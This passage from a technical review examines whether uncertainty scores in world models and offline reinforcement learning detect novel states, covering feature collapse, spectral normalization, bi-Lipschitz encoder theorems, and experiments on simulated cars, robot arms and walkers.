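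*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* proposes DDU, a method that drops the Gaussian process. DDU trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the training features. It treats low density as high uncertainty. Averaged over 25 runs, DDU distinguished CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, about the same as an ensemble of five networks (0.977).

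DDU scored much lower on ImageNet-O, a harder test set of objects from outside the usual ImageNet classes. Its creators chose images that an existing classifier confidently mistook for familiar ones. On these, DDU scored 0.594 with one residual network and 0.632 with a wider one. It still did better than the class probabilities of the same networks, which were at chance, and better than ensembles of three. But the gap between 0.979 and 0.594 indicates how much a score on a fixed test set depends on how the images were chosen.

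### Why separate densities do not rule out collisions

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* also compares the whole distributions of feature density for familiar and novel images. The familiar images were handwritten digits, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and the novel images were clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST. The two histograms overlapped for two older networks, LeNet and VGG-16, but not for a spectrally normalized ResNet-18. As with the deep kernels, the networks differed in more than spectral normalization, and the paper notes that residual connections alone may contribute to good performance.

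The lack of overlap rules out collapse for these clothing pictures, but it implies little about other images. If none of 10,000 test pictures collides with the training data, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 further pictures drawn at random from the same source would collide. That bound doesn't apply to pictures from other sources, such as faces or damaged digits. It also doesn't apply to the states a policy visits, because the policy doesn't draw them at random. If even one reachable state in a million combines familiar features with a high predicted reward, training may lead the policy to it.

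Smith and colleagues found that violations of their condition were rare among natural images, as described above. They then searched for feature collapse by altering an image in many small steps, choosing each step to leave the distance to the original features nearly unchanged. After enough steps, the image was far from the original in pixel distance, but its features had barely moved. They ran this search from 1,000 images and concluded that explicit optimization can find feature collapse even where natural test images hardly show it. A search over raw pixels can produce images that no camera would record, so the result concerns the encoder and does not establish which feature collisions a robot could reach.

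### Whether the score rises where predictions are wrong

An uncertainty penalty should be high where the model makes errors, and a model doesn't necessarily make errors on unfamiliar images. In 2022, Postels and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and degraded the test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity. This time the AUROC measured how well each uncertainty score separated wrong predictions from correct ones. They also trained networks to label every pixel of midday driving scenes in a simulator, then tested them on scenes with a sinking sun and increasing rain.

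| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities of a standard network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

DDU was excellent at recognizing house numbers, but it was the worst of the four in every column and slightly worse than chance on the driving scenes. Postels and colleagues explain that features contain much information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct, so a score based only on feature density also responds to harmless changes. For example, a darker street may have unusual features even where the network still labels the road correctly.

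They describe SNGP as the only single-network method that consistently beat the standard network's class probabilities, but in their own figures for the driving scenes the two are practically equal. SNGP's score takes the predictions into account, which gave it an advantage over DDU that doesn't come from the encoder.

Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the constraints in a test on handwritten digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. Stronger constraints should have made the scores more reliable if the constraints were the source of that reliability. Reliability clearly rose with constraint strength only for a method that trains the encoder to reconstruct its input. For DUQ's gradient penalty, stronger penalties went with less reliable scores (correlation −0.83). However, the first layer of the encoder in this experiment compressed 784 pixels into 100 numbers, so no setting could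 have made the encoder bi-Lipschitz.

Results are more favourable on a medical benchmark where the model predicts a number, which is closer to what a world model does. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used DUE to predict how much a treatment would help each person in a dataset of about 750, and referred the most uncertain cases to an expert. With 10% of cases referred, the typical error on the rest was 0.48, against 0.91 when they chose the referrals at random. For an ensemble of five networks, the figures were 0.76 and 1.14. DUE evidently assigned high uncertainty to many of the cases it predicted badly. The benchmark doesn't include a version of DUE without spectral normalization, so we can't tell how much the constraint contributed.

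### What the residual connections contribute

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) separates the effect of residual connections from that of a Lipschitz constraint, which earlier comparisons had combined. It compares encoders with neither, with residual connections only, and with both. On toy data, the combination reduced feature collapse, but the paper attributes most of the reduction to the residual connections. A residual block passes its input forward by default and has to learn to remove information, whereas a plain layer passes on only what its weights preserve.

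On simple image sets such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the full constraint could improve detection of novel images. On CIFAR-100 and on Camelyon, a set of tissue slides, it made no significant difference. Training the encoder to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse even in the toy examples.

The constraint also made predictions less accurate on familiar kinds of objects that looked different. In one test, a network trained on grey digits had to classify coloured ones. An encoder that must preserve distances has to represent colour, even though colour doesn't help identify the digit, which is the same trade-off as with the repainted workshop wall. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that representing colour introduces misleading associations.

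Pretraining had a larger effect in their experiments. For DUE with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the average detection score over five other datasets was 80.0 without pretraining and 90.2 after pretraining on ImageNet. Part of this gain may come from overlap, since one of the five datasets, STL10, takes its images from ImageNet.

In the 2026 benchmark of Hofman and colleagues, DUQ came close to ensembles with only one network on a task where a model repeatedly chose which CIFAR-10 images people should label next. That result depends on how quickly the classifier improved with the chosen labels, so it doesn't measure how far apart DUQ's features kept novel and familiar images.

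## Why an encoder that reduces dimension keeps some directions open

Most image encoders produce far fewer numbers than they receive, and no training method can make such an encoder bi-Lipschitz. Smith and colleagues prove this for every map from n numbers to fewer than n, using mathematics they regard as standard. Liu and colleagues agree in their 2022 paper, calling strict distance preservation "both impossible and likely undesirable".

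### The impossibility theorem

Suppose an encoder f turns n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and is bi-Lipschitz with positive constants a and b.

1. Different inputs have different features, because two inputs at distance d have features at least ad apart.
2. The encoder is continuous, because those features are at most bd apart.
3. Now add n − m zeros to every feature vector. This gives a map from n-dimensional space to itself that is still continuous and still gives different inputs different outputs.
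4. Brouwer proved in 1911 that the outputs of any such map form an open region, so every output has a small n-dimensional ball of other outputs around it. This is the invariance of domain theorem.
5. But every output ends in a zero, so the smallest change to its last number leaves the set of outputs. This contradicts step 4, so f can't exist.

Suppose f maps a square with sides of length 1 to a line, with a = 0.5 and b = 2. Points in the square are at most 1.41 apart, so all the features must fit in an interval of length 2.83. But if we place 121 points on the square in a grid, 0.1 apart, their features must be at least 0.05 apart and need an interval of length at least 120 × 0.05 = 6, so no such f exists. A smaller positive a could make room for this grid, but a fine enough grid would still need too long an interval.

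The proof reaches a contradiction by assuming only that the encoder is continuous and gives different inputs different features. It therefore also shows that every continuous encoder with fewer output dimensions than input dimensions gives some pair of different inputs exactly the same features. Such a pair exists in any open region of inputs, even a tiny one around a single photograph.

The two inputs in such a pair can be far apart. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, for any input and any distance r, there are two inputs that lie r away from it in opposite directions and have identical features. (For example, at any moment, two opposite points on Earth have the same temperature and air pressure.) But neither theorem identifies which inputs have identical features, so they might be two patterns of noise that no camera would ever record.

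### A long way in small steps

A direction v is open at a given input if Jv = 0, where J is the encoder's Jacobian at that input. A small step along v then has no first-order effect on the features or on any penalty computed from them. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. If the encoder produces 1,024 features, J has 1,024 rows and its rank is at most 1,024, which leaves at least 11,264 independent open directions.

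Smith and colleagues argue that many such steps can add up to a long distance. A step of length ε in one of these directions changes the features only in proportion to ε². If the change is exactly ε², 100 steps of 0.1 can cover a distance of 10 while the features move by at most 1. With 10,000 steps of 0.001, the distance is the same but the features move by at most 0.01.

The steps must keep roughly the same heading. Smith and colleagues require only that no two steps partly cancel each other, but this allows all 10,000 steps to be at right angles to one another, in which case the walk ends only 0.1 from its start. Keeping a heading is usually easy with so many open directions. Removing the part of a random heading that changes the features shortens it by only about 4%.

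### Why coarse differences can survive

Smith and colleagues also partly defend spectral normalization, using an argument about the frequencies in an image. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe sharp edges and fine texture.

Convolutional networks shrink images by downsampling, which means applying an ordinary operation to the full image and then keeping only some of the pixels, for example every second one. This turns the row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 into 1, 1, 1, 1, the same result as for a uniformly bright row. The coarser row 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 becomes 1, 1, 0, 0 and remains recognizable. Keeping every second pixel generally preserves waves longer than four pixels. Blurring the image first prevents fine stripes from turning into false coarse patterns, but the network still merges just as many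 images.

Coarse differences therefore reach the final features if the residual blocks between the downsampling steps preserve them. A convolution strengthens or weakens each wave separately, but the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, mixes the waves and could cancel a coarse difference. Smith and colleagues give two conditions under which a block x + g(x) should preserve at least a fixed fraction of the low-frequency distance between two inputs. The learned change g must shrink distances, and the low-frequency band must contain more of the difference between the inputs than any other band of the same width.

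These conditions are not quite enough. For example, the difference between the row (1, 1, 1, −0.9) and a row of zeros has four frequency components. The lowest, the average brightness, has a strength of 2.1, and the others have 1.9 each, so the low frequency dominates. If g applies the ReLU and multiplies the result by −0.7, the block turns the first row into (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.9) and leaves the zeros unchanged. Both rows now average zero, so the low-frequency difference is gone.

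A stricter condition does preserve some of the low-frequency distance. Let ρ be the length of the low-frequency part divided by the length of the whole difference, and suppose g multiplies distances by at most c. If c is less than ρ, at least 1 − c/ρ of the low-frequency distance survives, which is 44% when c = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9. The condition has to hold again at every block, and spectral normalization doesn't ensure that it does.

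### Natural images and deliberate search

In trained networks, coarse differences survive more often than the theory can explain. The following table gives the share of Fashion-MNIST cases in which g shrank the low-frequency difference, so the block couldn't cancel it.

| Bound c | Block 1 | Block 2 | Blocks 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
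| 6 | 95% | 92% | 100% |
| 9 | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| No normalization | 100% | 86% | 100% |

(The paper writes this check in two ways, and every network with c below 1 automatically passes the version that filters the images before applying g.) Low frequencies dominated the difference in 86% of cases for the images but in only 18% to 54% for the feature maps inside the network, so the result held far more often than its supposed cause.

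Results differed on other datasets. On CIFAR-10, Smith and colleagues found no violations in any block, even without normalization. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, violations were common in the first block, where only 55% to 69% of cases passed when c was at least 3 or the network had no normalization.

The constraint also did not improve detection of novel images in these networks. After training on CIFAR-10, networks without normalization detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.869 for networks normalized at c = 0.9. For images of house numbers, the AUROCs were 0.956 and 0.935, with more variation between runs. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier, by contrast, normalization helped a network with a Gaussian process on top.

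The earlier collision search, which takes random steps that barely change the feature distance, gave less reassuring results than the natural images did. On CIFAR-10, it moved images by about 4.47 in pixel distance, while the features moved by 0.67 in networks without normalization, 0.75 at c = 3 and 0.89 at c = 0.9. The strict bound made the features move about a third further, but the search still worked. Without the usual feature distance between two ordinary images for comparison, we can't tell how complete the collapse was.

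Smith and colleagues then placed a filter after every residual block to remove high frequencies. The search could no longer find coarse changes to an image that left the features nearly unchanged, but it still found fine ones. The filters also greatly reduced accuracy.

Random steps tend to produce noise, but a search can also aim for a particular picture. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023), Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues started from a photograph of a goose and moved it towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step, they removed the part of the change that would affect the classifier's confidence in "goose". The final image looks like a dog, yet the network classified it and every image along the way as a goose with very high confidence. The method also worked on networks trained to resist tampered images.

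This search holds only one number constant, the confidence, which is much easier than holding 1,024 features constant. The dog's features may well differ from the goose's, but an uncertainty score based only on the class probability would be low for this dog.

### When observations fill only part of the space

The theorem concerns all possible inputs, and real camera images are a tiny part of them. A Jenga tower has 54 blocks, and each block's position and orientation take six numbers to describe, so the whole tower takes 324. If the camera and lighting are fixed, the possible images of the tower form a set of at most 324 dimensions within the 12,288-dimensional space of pixel values.

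A bi-Lipschitz encoder can exist on such a set. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a smooth, bounded set of k dimensions (a compact manifold) has a bi-Lipschitz map into a space of between k and 2k dimensions. For the tower, 648 features would therefore be enough if its images form such a set. But the theorem does not limit how much the map may shrink distances, and it uses distance along the set rather than straight across pixel space.

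*Geometry-Preserving Encoder/Decoder in Latent Generative Models* (2025) proves a weaker bound that allows a fixed error in every distance, so states closer together than that error can still collapse. The proof covers the set with a finite net of points and uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a finite number of points can be mapped into fewer dimensions with little change in the distances between them.

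Training may not find a suitable encoder even when one exists. Zhan and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, on 20 points along a V-shaped curve. One feature is enough to represent the curve, because the V can be straightened into a line. But even with 256 units per layer, the encoders gave overlapping features to points on different arms of the V.

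Constraints on local stretching don't solve this problem. A strip of paper can fold onto itself without stretching or shrinking anywhere, so that distant parts of the strip lie on top of each other. When Zhan and colleagues ran tests on a rolled-up sheet of points, the methods that constrained only local stretching failed to preserve the sheet's structure.

Their own method adds a penalty whenever two distant training points have features too close together. It worked even when the training data were unevenly spread. In one test, they rotated a handwritten 3 in steps of 1 degree over some ranges and 10 degrees over the rest. But every range had some data. The guarantee also assumes that the data cover the whole set, so it doesn't apply to towers that fall in ways missing from the recordings.

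An encoder that reduces dimension can still closely preserve distances in its training data. *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (Goldenberg, Schram and colleagues, 2023) predicts the state of three capacitors in a particle accelerator's electrical equipment from seven simulated signals with 1,000 readings each. It reduces these 7,000 numbers to 64 by keeping the directions in which the training data vary most. This shortened each training example by at most about 0.015, from an original length of more than 39. The 64 features also tracked the original distances better than the features of a spectrally normalized layer did.

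This encoder erases any change at right angles to the 64 directions. The training data hardly vary in the erased directions, so the erasure doesn't show up in that data, but a new fault could lie in one of them. When Goldenberg and colleagues tested capacitor values below the training range, the typical prediction error rose from about 5 to 41 picofarads. The average calibration error, which measures how far the stated uncertainty is from the actual errors, rose from 0.02 to 0.33. The other three models were also badly calibrated on these values. The study doesn't establish how much of this came from the erased directions.

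### What a policy can reach

A policy affects the camera image only by changing the world. It can't set the 12,288 pixel values one by one, so most of the 11,264 open directions may be irrelevant to it.

Suppose an arm receives seven numbers per step, one for each joint. A 20-step plan contains 140 numbers, so small changes to the plan can move the final image in at most 140 independent directions. If the encoder's open directions were random, they would almost certainly not include any of these 140 or their combinations, because 140 + 11,264 is less than 12,288. An overlap becomes unavoidable only when the plan can move the image in more than 1,024 independent directions, which would take at least 147 steps. The arm and the tower together have only 331 ways to move, so even a longer plan could not exceed this encoder's limit of 1,024.

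Dimension counting therefore doesn't prove that a policy has a low-penalty direction. But training tends to make the encoder discard whatever never varied in the recordings or didn't help prediction, and this may include a twist that the arm can easily cause.

The states that a policy visits may also form a thin set, but the set depends on the policy. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) proves that, over a short time from a given state, the states visited concentrate near a manifold of at most 2d + 1 dimensions, where d is the number of values in each action. For a simulated cheetah with six joint motors, the bound is 13. The proof assumes a very wide two-layer policy network and an environment without randomness. In four simulated robot tasks, the estimated dimension was below the bound.

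They also tested a system with one action value and 3 to 10 state values. Every state of this system is reachable through some sequence of actions, but the states that 1,000 sampled policies visited filled no more than about three dimensions. An encoder could therefore preserve distances perfectly on the low-dimensional set of recorded states. Further training may then move the policy to a different low-dimensional set, which the encoder may have mapped onto the first.

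In many standard tests, the encoder doesn't reduce dimension. Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, has 17 state values and 6 action values. An encoder that turns these 23 numbers into 256 features can be bi-Lipschitz. Training or design can still make it collapse, since a wide layer may ignore some of its inputs, but the theorem doesn't make this unavoidable. A good result on Walker2d therefore doesn't show that the same method would work with camera images.

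### Which distances to preserve

An encoder that preserved pixel distance perfectly might still not preserve the differences that matter. Losing high frequencies makes this worse, because a repainted wall is a broad change that survives downsampling, while a thin crack in a beam consists mostly of high frequencies. An encoder that kept only coarse differences would give the harmless repainting a high penalty and might miss the dangerous crack.

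*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves a related result about detecting anomalies by flagging the inputs with the lowest probability density. Even when the density is known exactly, an invertible change of coordinates, which loses no information, can produce any ranking of the inputs by density. Such a change can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly even if the overall distribution must stay the same.

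Suppose 99% of the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1% between 1 and 2. The densities are 0.99 and 0.01. Stretching the first interval by a factor of 1,000 lowers its density to 0.00099, so the rare inputs look about ten times as typical as the common ones.

This stretch is bi-Lipschitz, with factors of 1 and 1,000. Tighter factors help less when there are many features. If an encoder with ten inputs and ten features changes distances by factors between 0.5 and 2, it can still change the ratio of two densities by a factor of up to 4¹⁰, or about a million. A score based on distance is more robust, because the same encoder can change the ratio of two distances by a factor of at most 4.

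Le Lan and Dinh also construct an image in which almost all pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but they have the same density as the black ones because the shades of black are spread over a volume of colour values 1,000 times as large. Even with a perfect density model, only the dark grey pixels count as anomalies.

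They conclude that a designer has to build in prior knowledge about which differences matter. One way is to divide the density of the data by that of a "background" distribution. Invertible changes of coordinates don't affect this ratio, but the designer has to guess how anomalies are distributed.

Valentin proposes a more direct test for safety certification: withholding part of the data from training and checking whether the features of the withheld data collapse onto those of the training data. For the aircraft camera, one could withhold every approach with a large sideways offset from the runway. The test covers only the differences that the designer thought to withhold.

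## What happens when a policy or planner chooses the states

Valentin's proposal, like the image benchmarks, tests an encoder on data that a designer set aside in advance. During training, however, a policy moves towards whatever states raise its objective, and the designer learns only afterwards which those are. To show that feature collapse misled a policy, an experiment would have to establish that the policy reached novel states, the encoder gave them familiar features, the penalty stayed low as a result, and the true error was high. Most experiments measure only some of these, so their results usually have other possible explanations.

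### A car that escapes only in imagination

Seo and colleagues' simulated car comes closest to a full demonstration. It always drives at 1 metre per second and can only steer left, steer right or go straight. The forbidden region lies more than 0.6 metres to either side of a centre line, and none of the 1,000 training runs enters it. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so a car heading straight for the region has to start turning 0.8 metres before the edge. The safety filter must recognize states that look harmless but from which the car can no longer avoid the region.

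The filter learns entirely inside the world model to rate each state by the most dangerous moment along the safest path from it. The training data contain no failures, so the uncertainty score is the only sign of danger, and an imagined step counts as a failure if its score exceeds a threshold. But once the imagined car crosses the edge, it reappears in a safe place, as described earlier. A score computed only from the predicted features is then low, so the path seems to contain no dangerous moment.

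Seo and colleagues calculated the correct answer at each point in a grid of positions and headings and compared each filter's ratings with those answers. They then let each filter steer the car from safe starting points.

| Score | Safe states recognized | Unsafe states recognized | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of features | 99% | 56% | 64% |
| Density of features and action | 98% | 87% | 77% |
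| Largest noise estimate | 79% | 88% | 79% |
| Plain ensemble disagreement | 89% | 97% | 94% |
| Ensemble disagreement with noise removed | 93% | 95% | 97% |

(In the original tables, "positive" means safe. One sentence in the appendix reads the other way, but a test of the threshold settles it. A higher threshold triggers fewer alarms, and raising it increased the true-positive rate from 0.93 to 0.98 while the true-negative rate fell from 0.95 to 0.43.)

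Adding the action to the density score raised the share of unsafe states it detected by 31 percentage points, but raised the share of safe runs by only 13. One possible reason is that training favors paths with a high safety rating, so it tends to lead to unsafe states that the score misses. Plain disagreement detected the most unsafe states but did not produce the safest driving. So the ranking of scores on a fixed grid is only a rough guide to how they perform in training.

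Seo and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a cutoff from held-out data. For each of 500 held-out runs, they found the score that only 5% of the steps exceeded, then took the 476th smallest of these 500 scores as the threshold. In at least 95% of new runs of the same kind, no more than 5% of the steps should then trigger an alarm. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that novel states will trigger an alarm. A score with the same value for every state would also satisfy the guarantee, but would never trigger an alarm.

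In the car experiment, a novel situation received familiar features and a low score. However, this error occurred in the predictor, which computes the next features from the current features and the action. The encoder processes only the images from which each imagined run starts. Seo and colleagues did not report how the encoder represents real images of a car inside the region, so the experiment is consistent with feature collapse in the encoder but does not establish it. Spectral normalization of the encoder would not directly prevent the predictor's error, because it does not constrain the predictor.

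In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The data contained 1,000 careful runs and 50 random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. A filter without an uncertainty score rated 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the filter with the best ensemble score. Over about 10,000 starting points, the first filter kept the car safe 98% of the time and the second 97%. But in 181 difficult starts with the car facing the obstacle, the shares were 63% and 82%.

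With 500 random runs instead of 50, the filters no longer differed in recognizing danger. Both had a balanced accuracy (the average of the recognition rates for safe and unsafe states) of 0.97. This suggests that missing data caused the original errors, but it doesn't show which part of the model, such as the encoder or the predictor, handled the missing states badly.

### Limits and penalties on a robot arm

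Seo and colleagues ran a harder test in which a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. A policy trained for the task proposed the actions, and a filter could override them. They trained the world model on 3,000 attempts, both safe and unsafe, and tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
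|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| No uncertainty score | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Largest noise estimate | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Plain ensemble disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Ensemble disagreement with noise removed | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Plain disagreement had the lowest failure rate, although the text reports that the noise-free score did. The difference of two percentage points is small enough to be chance. The difference in unfinished attempts is too large to be chance, with 280 under plain disagreement and 80 under the noise-free score. Among finished attempts, 25% failed with plain disagreement and 22% with the noise-free score.

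Every score reduced failures compared with the filter without one. The scores also kept the arm in situations that the model predicted better. The model's average loss on the visited trajectories was about 60 without a score and between 39 and 43 with one. But even with the noise-free score, the arm failed in one in five attempts. Seo and colleagues note that a world model can also be wrong about familiar situations, so some of these failures may be unrelated to novelty. They did not check whether the arm's novel states shared features with familiar ones.

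The same task also allows a comparison between a score used as a limit and one used as a penalty. Seo and colleagues trained another policy with LOMPO, the image-based method described earlier, and subtracted the noise-free ensemble score from the reward with λ = 0.5. This policy failed in 63% of attempts, and in 95% on a harder version with different block sizes, weights and friction. When they added their safety filter to the policy, the failure rates fell to 26% and 36%, although 33% and 23% of attempts remained unfinished.

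A limit on uncertainty can block an action that still looks attractive after a penalty. Suppose the model predicts that an unfamiliar pull will succeed and earn a reward of 10, and the uncertainty score is 6. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, the penalty is 3, so the pull still appears to be worth 7. A limit of 2 on the uncertainty score rules out the pull, whatever the predicted reward.

The penalized policy's failures are therefore not good evidence of feature collapse, since the uncertainty score may have been high but weighted too lightly to change the policy's behavior. The filter had also learned from labels of past failures, which may explain part of its advantage over the penalized policy. Seo and colleagues report only one value of the penalty weight λ, so a higher one might have worked better.

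The results on the real Jenga tower were clearer. Of the 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, about 41 still toppled it with a filter that had no uncertainty score, and about 4 did with a filter that had one. The filter without the score had a stricter safety margin, which should have helped it.

The researchers also changed the scene's appearance. When the target block was a different colour, ensemble disagreement stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. When the scene looked very different from the training data, disagreement stayed high even for the filter's own action, and the robot halted. At least in these examples, the encoder had not merged the very different scenes with familiar ones, but a tower that twists in a new way is a subtler change.

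### An optimizer that searches the features directly

In most of these experiments, a policy chooses actions and the model predicts the features that follow. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) adds an opponent that changes the predicted features. The opponent looks for the worst plausible outcome while the robot looks for safe actions. For example, the opponent might simulate a car's steering suddenly working in reverse.

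The opponent can also exploit the world model's errors. The model may assign a high probability to features that correspond to no possible scene, and the opponent can use them to make a safe action look dangerous. To prevent this, the method penalizes next features with a low density under the training data. In tests with a car subject to random position disturbances, the method's failure rate was 2.1%, compared with 21.8% for a filter that considered only the model's average prediction.

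The error here makes the robot too cautious, and the encoder isn't the cause. The density penalty can exclude strange features, but it can't detect ordinary features that belong to the wrong scene, so the car that reappeared in a safe place would pass.

### Penalties on states that a policy exploited

A more direct experiment, in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compares the penalty with the true error on the states that policies reach. It uses simulated robots whose inputs are joint positions and velocities rather than images. As a baseline, the paper trains models on one dataset and tests them on others that different policies had collected in the same environment.

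For the second test, they trained policies inside the model for 500 rounds without a penalty. They selected the five policies whose predicted returns most exceeded their real returns and recorded the states and actions these policies chose in the model. Then they loaded each recorded state into the true simulator, took the same action, and measured how far the model's predicted next state was from the simulator's.

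The table gives rank correlations between penalty and error. A value of 1 means that ranking the transitions by penalty gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 means that the two rankings are uncorrelated.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
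| Largest difference between members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise estimate | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| LOMPO's penalty | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the ensemble penalties became much less accurate on the states that the policies had exploited, but on Hopper, a one-legged jumper, their accuracy hardly changed. Penalties that do well on held-out data can therefore stay accurate under exploitation, but this isn't guaranteed. LOMPO's penalty did badly in most columns, perhaps because its designers intended it for feature-based models of images.

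The policies were trained without a penalty, so they had no incentive to reach states where it was low. The drop in correlation on HalfCheetah came from the change in states alone. Training against the penalty could lower the correlation further, because the policy would then be trained to reach states with high predicted reward and low penalty, or raise it by keeping the policy near the data. This experiment doesn't show which would happen.

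The paper does mention feature collapse when discussing another result. As a penalty, the ensemble's standard deviation identified the 10% of transitions with the largest prediction errors with an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC fell to 0.79 when the target was the 10% of transitions furthest from the training data. The paper suggests that the networks may give distant inputs similar features.

The paper did not examine the features, so this result is consistent with collapse but doesn't demonstrate it. The result may also be harmless, since an uncertainty penalty should be low for a distant state that the model predicts correctly. The paper suggests that accurate predictions far from the data may be one reason model-based methods succeed. In its rollouts, the error often jumped for a few steps and then fell again instead of growing steadily with distance.

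### Narrow data and uninformative penalties

When the observations were images, narrow training data caused a different problem. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022), Lu, Ball and colleagues adapted DreamerV2, a world-model method, to fixed datasets. They subtracted the disagreement among seven networks from the reward as an uncertainty penalty. For a simulated walker, they trained one world model on each of five datasets, ranging from random movements to expert walking, and measured the penalty each model gave to 1,024 states from the random dataset.

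| Penalty on random-policy states | Trained on expert data | Medium and expert | Medium | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.262 | 0.338 | 0.341 | 0.226 | 0.223 |
| Standard deviation | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.040 |

A walker that moves at random mostly lies on the ground, and the expert data contain few such states. The expert-trained model should therefore give them the highest penalty, but its penalty is well below those of the two models trained with medium-level data. Its penalty is still higher than those of the models whose training data included random movements, so it partly reflected the novelty.

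These averages are hard to compare because each model learns its own features. If one model's outputs vary twice as much as another's, its disagreement may be larger for that reason alone. A better test would compare the expert model's penalty on random movements with its penalty on expert walking, but Lu and colleagues don't report the second number.

When training a policy, the variation in the penalty matters more than its average. An episode in this task doesn't end when the walker falls, so a constant penalty would lower every policy's return equally and leave their ranking unchanged. The expert-trained model's penalty varied the least, and the researchers report that it often varied less along a trajectory too, which made it uninformative.

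The resulting policy scored 4.8 out of 100, while a policy that imitated the expert recordings scored 91.5. Training on five times as much expert data raised the first policy's score only to 7.1. The same method reached 28.7 when trained on random movements, which themselves averaged 4.2. The world model evidently benefited more from variety in the data than from skill.

Lu and colleagues suggest a cause other than feature collapse. DreamerV2 divides its features into a deterministic part, which carries information from earlier steps, and a random part. The ensemble predicts only the random part, so the penalty may miss uncertainty about the deterministic part. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation. The result could also come from collapse in the encoder, or from all seven networks making the same wrong prediction.

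Another of their experiments gives some evidence of what an encoder does with novel images. They trained world models on images of walkers with one background and set of colours, then tested them on walkers with another. DreamerV2 includes a decoder that turns features back into images. In many cases, the decoded image showed the correct pose but a background from the training data.

This looks like a harmless form of feature collapse, in which the encoder drops an unfamiliar background and keeps the pose. But a decoder that has learned only one kind of background may draw it even when the features differ, so this isn't proof of collapse. A model trained on two backgrounds did worse with a third. Its decoded images switched between the two familiar backgrounds partway through an episode, and the pose became confused. Here the novel background affected features that the policy needed.

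### A good score that the policy can't minimize

Feature collapse makes the penalty too low for novel states, but a score can also pass a fixed test and then fail in training when the penalty is correctly high. In experiments by Nikulin and colleagues, the penalty was high for novel actions, but training couldn't move the policy back to familiar ones.

Their score is the error in imitating a random network, described earlier. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) had judged it too weak to separate recorded actions from others. Nikulin and colleagues repeated the test with a simulated walker, computing the score for recorded actions, recorded actions with different amounts of noise, and random actions. The score separated the recorded actions from the others about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks did.

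The reason for the disagreement isn't certain. In the published code of Rezaeifar and colleagues, the imitating network had two fewer layers than the random network, which could prevent it from learning even the familiar inputs. But their paper doesn't list the final settings, so Nikulin and colleagues don't conclude that this difference caused the disagreement.

Policies trained with the score still performed poorly. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the estimated return from the objective, leaving only the penalty and a small reward for randomness. The policy should then have copied the recorded actions, which have the lowest penalty. But the penalty stayed far above its value on recorded actions with most ways of feeding the state and action into the random network. The policy sometimes moved further from those actions.

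A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the recorded action is 0 and the score for an action a is

u(a) = a² + 0.1(1 − cos 40a)

The score is 0 for the recorded action and between 1 and 1.2 at a = 1, so a fixed test would separate the two perfectly. But the slope of the score is

2a + 4 sin 40a

which changes sign many times between 0 and 1. A policy that starts at a = 1 and follows the slope downhill stops at about 0.93, in the nearest dip, with a score of 0.88. Without the small ripple, it would go all the way to 0.

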